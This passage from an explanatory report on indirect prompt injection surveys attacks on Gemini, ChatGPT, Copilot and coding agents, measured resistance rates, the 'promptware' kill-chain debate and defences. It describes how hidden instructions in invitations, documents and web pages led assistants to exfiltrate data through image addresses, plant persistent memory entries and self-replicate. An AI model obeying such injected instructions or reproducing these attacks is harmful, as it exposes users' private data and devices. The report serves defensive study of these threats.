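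In its statement, Google called the attacks "theoretical", but they were not theoretical in the ordinary sense. The researchers had sent Google videos in which its products opened windows and started a video call. Google could reproduce and stop the attack, and in the same statement it credited the researchers with helping to "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack". Google may have meant that nobody had used the attacks against real customers, and the study offers no evidence that anyone had.

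### GeminiJack

In December 2025, the company Noma Security disclosed another attack, which it called GeminiJack, on Gemini Enterprise, Google's set of assistants for companies. The flaw it exploited also affected Vertex AI Search, which companies use to build their own search tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, Noma discovered the flaw in June 2025 and told Google the same day.

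The attacker shares a document, or sends an email or calendar invitation, that contains hidden instructions. When an employee later runs an ordinary search of the company's data, Gemini retrieves that item with the other results. SC Media explained that the instructions make Gemini run a search the attacker chose and put the results into the address of an image. When the employee's browser tries to load the image, it sends the results to the attacker. Noma recorded a video of the attack working.

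The stakes are higher than in the attacks on private users, because a company's assistant may be able to search a large store of mail, calendars and documents. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* describes the attack as needing no user interaction. TechNadu's *New AI-Native Threat* more precisely describes it as needing none "beyond a normal search", which Nassi and colleagues would have called half a click.

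GeminiJack also shows that a defence in one product may be absent from a related one. In its June 2025 post, Google said EchoLeak, an earlier attack that leaked data through images, did not apply to Gemini because Gemini would not display images from outside addresses. The post covered the Gemini app and Gemini in Workspace, but that same month Noma used an image to extract data from Gemini Enterprise. Google has since updated both products affected by GeminiJack. Noma called the flaw an "architectural weakness", and its research lead, Sasi Levi, told SC Media that detecting such attacks requires inspecting every source that feeds the assistant's context.

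### How well current models resist

In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026), who works on Google's AI security team, wrote in April that indirect injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". This is close to David C's view that nobody may ever eliminate it. Gavish describes a cycle in which Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated tools, outside researchers and public reports, then generates variations and uses them to retrain its defences. If an attack needs a quick response, staff can change a rule about links or tool calls without waiting to retrain a model. Google tests each improvement by simulating attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with the defence on and off. Gavish reports that attacks now succeed less often but gives no rates, so outsiders cannot tell how today's Gemini would respond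 to an invitation containing a malicious prompt.

OpenAI does publish rates. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79 percent of indirect injections in the company's own test, compared with 96.23 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell from 3.77 to 0.21 percent, a factor of about 18. The attacks came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in other models (OpenAI, *GPT-Red*, 2026). OpenAI also uses this approach to train its models to resist attacks, so the test may overstate their resistance.

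In a harder, outside test, the security company Gray Swan selected 1,810 attacks from its public competitions and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. The estimate was 8.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The competitions took place before Astra's release, so an attacker who adapts to the new model might succeed more often.

OpenAI's cheaper models resist indirect prompt injection less well than Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers the models behind ChatGPT since October. 鲍, in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, reports that Sol, for paying users, resisted 97.13 percent of indirect injections, and Luna, for free users, 95.80 percent. Luna's failure rate of 4.20 percent is 20 times Astra's. It is also higher than the 2.94 percent that TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*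 gives for the previous Luna in August, so OpenAI's free model became easier to attack if the test stayed the same.

In results from February 2026, the success of injection attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 depended heavily on what the model was doing. VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 percent of the time. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 percent. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, so some test cases must have been much harder to break than others. In June, Anthropic reported that its newer Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on a Gray Swan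 injection benchmark.

Even a small failure rate matters when an attack takes almost no effort to repeat. Nassi and colleagues note that reaching more victims only means sending more invitations. If someone sent a poisoned invitation to 10,000 people and their assistants all processed it, a failure rate of 0.21 percent would mean about 21 successful attacks, and Luna's rate would mean about 420. These figures are only illustrative because, as TechRepublic points out, percentages like OpenAI's do not give the probability of a real breach.

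## The survey of thirty-six cases and the dispute over calling prompts malware

By the start of 2026, researchers had published dozens of attacks like those on Gemini, under the general name "prompt injection". Brodt and colleagues think this name obscures how much the attacks have changed. They divide an attack into seven stages, which they use to compare 36 cases from February 2023 to January 2026. This kind of model is called a kill chain, and it is meant to show defenders where they could interrupt an attack. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin published a well-known one for computer intrusions in 2011.

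The seven stages are:

1. **Initial access:** the attacker's instructions enter the model's context through prompt injection.
2. **Privilege escalation:** a jailbreak gets the model to do something it would otherwise refuse.
3. **Reconnaissance:** the prompt makes the model work out which data, tools and agents it can reach.
4. **Persistence:** the instructions outlast a single answer, either in the assistant's memory or in stored content that it may retrieve again.
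5. **Command and control:** the assistant keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker over the internet.
6. **Lateral movement:** the attack spreads to other agents, applications, users or devices.
7. **Actions on objective:** the assistant does the harm the attacker wanted.

In October 2024, Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT, called ZombAI, that included five of these stages. ChatGPT opened a web page he had prepared, and the page's text entered its context (initial access). The text overrode ChatGPT's existing instructions (privilege escalation) and made it save a new entry in its long-term memory (persistence). The entry contained an instruction to fetch further orders from a page on the code-hosting site GitHub, and ChatGPT includes its memories in every new conversation. Rehberger could change those orders at any time (command and control). The objective was to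 steal the user's data. The attack involved no reconnaissance and did not spread.

Reconnaissance comes later here than in Lockheed Martin's model, where attackers study a target before breaking in. Someone who plants a prompt on a web page may not know which application will retrieve it, so reconnaissance has to wait until the prompt is inside. Most attackers write for one particular product and can skip this stage. Command and control is also optional, but it requires persistence.

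### What the survey found

| Period | Cases | Two or three stages | Four stages | Five stages | Share with four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 58% |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 71% |

No case has more than five stages. Only two, ZombAI and Reprompt, achieved command and control through prompts alone. Reprompt was a January 2026 attack in which a link made Microsoft's Copilot keep fetching prompts from the attacker's server. In a few other cases, the prompt got an assistant to run ordinary malware, which then provided the remote control.

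Two of the recent cases spread. ZombieAgent, which the security company Radware published in January 2026, used an email or file to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, then stole data and copied itself to other victims. Rehberger's AgentHopper targeted AI coding assistants and spread through the repositories where programmers share code. Coding assistants account for seven of the 21 latest cases, partly because they can run code and often have access to passwords and keys.

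Brodt and colleagues give three different totals for attacks with four or more stages: "at least twenty-one" in the abstract, "at least fifteen" in the introduction, and 22 when the rows of their table are added up. Counting the stages case by case also gives 22. The introduction's fifteen is the table's figure for the last period alone.

The survey concludes that attacks have progressed from two or three stages to "routinely" four or more. The number of attacks with at least four stages rose from 0 to 7 to 15, but much of the second increase comes from having more cases. At the 2024 rate, the 21 cases in the latest period would include about 12 such attacks. The maximum has not risen since March 2024, when Morris II reached five stages. The clearest change is from 2023 to 2024, but the survey has only three cases from 2023.

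How the cases were chosen matters more than the arithmetic. Brodt and colleagues call them "prominent" and "popular" but give no rule for including a case. Nearly all are demonstrations by academics, independent researchers or security companies. Rehberger alone produced 12 of the 36, and Nassi and his colleagues produced three, each with five stages. Together they produced five of the nine longest attacks. The trend may therefore reflect what a few skilled people chose to build. Researchers also have little reason to publish the same simple data theft twice. The abstract describes the cases as affecting production systems, but Morris II and the shop chatbot were first demonstrated on the researchers' own software.

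Brodt and colleagues published no rules for assigning stages either. For GeminiJack, the entry under privilege escalation is "Zero-click RAG", which describes how the attack starts, not how it overcomes a refusal. The entries for EchoLeak and for an August 2024 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot have the same problem. Without privilege escalation, all three attacks drop from four stages to three, and the total falls from 22 to 19. Brodt and colleagues also count the shop chatbot attack as lateral movement, though it reached only the database that the chatbot was built to use.

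### Thefts and attacks in the wild

Brodt and colleagues describe the Freysa "heist" of November 2024, in which someone persuaded an AI agent to release about $47,000 in cryptocurrency, as the first real financial impact of promptware. However, Freysa was a public contest. Players paid to send messages to an agent instructed never to release the money, and whoever got it to do so won the pot. The 482nd attempt succeeded. The winner was playing by the rules, but the contest is still good evidence that instructions to a model are not a safe way to protect money.

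The theft from aixbt, a cryptocurrency agent, was a real crime. Brodt and colleagues don't include it in their 36 cases, but they cite it twice as an example of what promptware can steal. One headline in their reference list says the agent was "scammed" into sending the money, while another says a hacker gained "unauthorized 'dashboard access'". If the second is right, the attacker began by breaking into the operators' controls, and the case would fail their own test for promptware, which requires a prompt to start the attack.

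Better evidence of criminal intent comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In December 2025, it reported a scam ad for "military glasses" on a page with hidden instructions for AI systems that review ads. The page contained 24 separate attempts to gain approval. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published the following March, calls this the first real-world bypass of AI ad review, but Unit 42 also admits there that it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed ad checker. The team found other pages with instructions to delete a database, buy a subscription or recommend a fake betting site, again without evidence that an assistant obeyed.

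Such pages are rare. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for wording typical of injections. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or about one host in 87,000. Site operators had written four-fifths of these. Across all their sources, common aims included protecting content and detecting AI bots, and the most widespread template was a request for random numbers. When Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise injected pages, the highest compliance rate was 8 percent, among smaller models given plain text. Rates were between 0.2 and 1.1 percent when the pages kept their structure. The search would miss an attack with unusual wording, and it did not cover private email or calendars, where the Gemini attacks took place.

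Google searched the same public archive and reported in April 2026 that it found mostly pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, and search engine manipulation. The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Even the pages with destructive commands seemed to come from individuals experimenting or joking, and they didn't use the advanced methods in recent research.

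This appears to be changing. In *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Underhill (2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for the purpose, two months before the phishing emails that Mascellino described. Worms remain a forecast. In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, the security writer Daniel Miessler suggested the same month that one could be the first big AI hack, once enough people have an assistant reading their email.

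In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found self-replicating prompts that worked on its own models. The simplest was an email that made an assistant reply in Spanish and quote the whole message, so the reply also contained the instructions. A more complicated one worked on GPT-5.5, so the weakness was not limited to the 2024 models that spread Morris II. Cross (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that OpenAI saw no impact outside simulated tool calls. OpenAI also had no sign of such prompts in real incidents, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), and now includes them in the training of future models.

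### Is a prompt malware?

Brodt and colleagues' case for the malware label does not depend on the survey's trend. They point out that the attacks' outcomes match types of malware that security staff already know. The Gemini attack that streamed video was spyware, ZombAI stole information, and Morris II was a worm. They also argue that SQL injection usually harms one database, while an injected prompt can misuse anything the application has permission to use. This contrast is slightly overstated because, as David C notes, SQL injection can sometimes let an attacker run code on the database server. But an assistant connected to email, files and home devices still gives an attacker more to misuse.

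Their third argument is that people who think of prompt injection as a single flaw tend to look for a single fix. In a February 2026 essay for the website Lawfare, Brodt and colleagues call instead for a strategy that "assumes initial access will occur" and tries to break the chain afterwards. Companies already defend against malware this way, by limiting what it can do on an infected computer as well as trying to keep it out.

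Brodt and colleagues have softened the label themselves. The title of their first version, dated 14 January 2026, described how prompt injections evolved into "a Multi-Step Malware". The version of 10 February changed the phrase to "a Multistep Malware Delivery Mechanism". It also added Feldman to the original three authors, and reconnaissance and command and control to the original five stages. The new title suits attacks in which a prompt gets an assistant to install a conventional program. It suits Morris II less well, because that prompt delivers only itself. The revised paper still defines promptware as "prompt-initiated malware", so Brodt and colleagues have not settled whether the prompt is the malware or a means of delivering it.

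Mahesh Babu of the security company Kodem criticised the label two days after the paper's first version appeared. In Kodem's *Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem* (2026), he calls the paper "directionally right and operationally incomplete". He objects that promptware has no executable program, that its persistence is often a matter of chance, and that the harm it does depends on permissions.

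These differences are real, but none rules out the label. Attackers have long used scripts, which are also text that another program interprets, and Brodt and colleagues consider scripts the closest relative of promptware. Permissions limit ordinary malware too. Criminals also use other unreliable attacks, such as phishing emails, most of which fail. Unreliability matters more to an investigator, because a captured program will usually do the same thing again in a laboratory, whereas a captured prompt may do nothing once the vendor has updated the model.

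Babu's objection to the second stage is harder to answer. He argues that many serious failures need no jailbreak, because the model behaves as designed and the surrounding application gives it too much power. He thinks the boundary that matters is what the tools are authorised to do, and that calling a jailbreak "privilege escalation" encourages companies to work on the model's refusals instead. In the revised paper, Brodt and colleagues accept that injection alone is sometimes enough, but they still record privilege escalation in 33 of the 36 cases. These include the Gemini attacks, although the assistant had little reason to refuse to turn on the boiler.

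He also doubted that two analysts would assign the same stages to an incident. The GeminiJack entry suggests he was right, and the revision adds no rules for assigning stages. It only partly addresses his complaint that the first version left out reconnaissance, because he meant the attacker's choice of target before entry, and the new stage covers reconnaissance after entry.

Another worry is that calling prompts malware blames the prompt and distracts from the root flaw, which is that models do not separate instructions from data. A company might then buy a scanner for bad prompts and leave its assistant's permissions alone. David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a prompt endlessly. Brodt and colleagues can reply that they name the same root flaw and recommend defending against the later stages of an attack because nobody can fix that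 flaw in current models. Babu thinks even this is too pessimistic. He argues that although developers cannot separate instructions from data inside the model, they can add controls around it by checking each tool call and limiting access. His advice, "assume initial access, design for containment", is almost the same as theirs.

The vocabulary has spread despite the dispute. SC Media's *Promptware kill chain* described the seven stages to security professionals, and in November 2026 Check Point's *Prompt Adware* applied another malware category to hidden instructions that influence AI agents. This shows that the comparison with malware appeals to the industry, though a security vendor has an interest in naming new threats.

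### Other ways to describe the problem

The comparison with SQL injection is accurate about the cause of the problem but misleading about the remedy. David C says that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after databases had become part of most websites, and that developers adopted safer defaults only after years of breaches. He fears a similar wave of attacks as companies add language models to everything.

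He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy". Developers can normally fix such a program, but he argues that with a language model they can only reduce the risk, and that a model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. His argument is convincing about the model's confusion but less convincing about its powers, because the privilege rule he relays would limit the damage even if the model stayed confused. Under that rule, however, an assistant could do very little after opening a stranger's email.

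Willison's "lethal trifecta", from June 2025, is narrower but easier to apply. It consists of exposure to untrusted content, access to private data, and a way to send information out. An attacker can use an application to steal data only if it has all three, so removing any one prevents the theft. GeminiJack involved all three. The boiler attack needed no private data and sent nothing out, so an application without the full trifecta could still let an attacker turn on the boiler.

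The kill chain covers both attacks, as well as worms and poisoned memories, so it is more useful for describing an incident afterwards. The trifecta and the privilege rule are clearer guides for a developer deciding whether to connect an assistant to email.

### Defences at each stage

Brodt and colleagues also sorted 21 kinds of defence by stage and rated the effort and inconvenience of each, using their own judgement rather than experiments. They conclude that researchers have concentrated on the first two stages and neglected the later ones, with three defences against lateral movement, three against command and control, and none against reconnaissance. Their list only partly supports this, because it has seven kinds of defence for the final stage, such as checking that an action fits the user's request before a tool runs, compared with three specifically for entry and five for jailbreaking.

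Most of these defences make an attack less likely or limit its damage. Few prevent attacks outright, and Brodt and colleagues find that the strong preventive ones make an application less useful. One gives untrusted content to a separate model so that it never mixes with the user's instructions, but this makes it harder to hold a flowing conversation. Another runs the assistant's actions in an isolated environment, which limits the harm they can do but also the useful work. Fixed policies on what the assistant may do can reduce usefulness a little or a lot, depending on how strict they are.

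In a less restrictive approach, the assistant plans every step from the user's request before it opens any outside content, so an injected instruction can't add a step to that plan. Attackers responded by writing instructions that take effect after the user's next message, when the assistant makes a new plan, which is why the Gemini assistants often acted one message late.

Defences at later stages can still stop an attack that has got this far. ZombAI depended on a new entry in ChatGPT's memory, so asking the user to approve the entry before saving it could have stopped the attack, provided the user read the request. The lack of any defence against reconnaissance has mattered less so far, because only one of the 36 cases, the shop chatbot attack, used reconnaissance.
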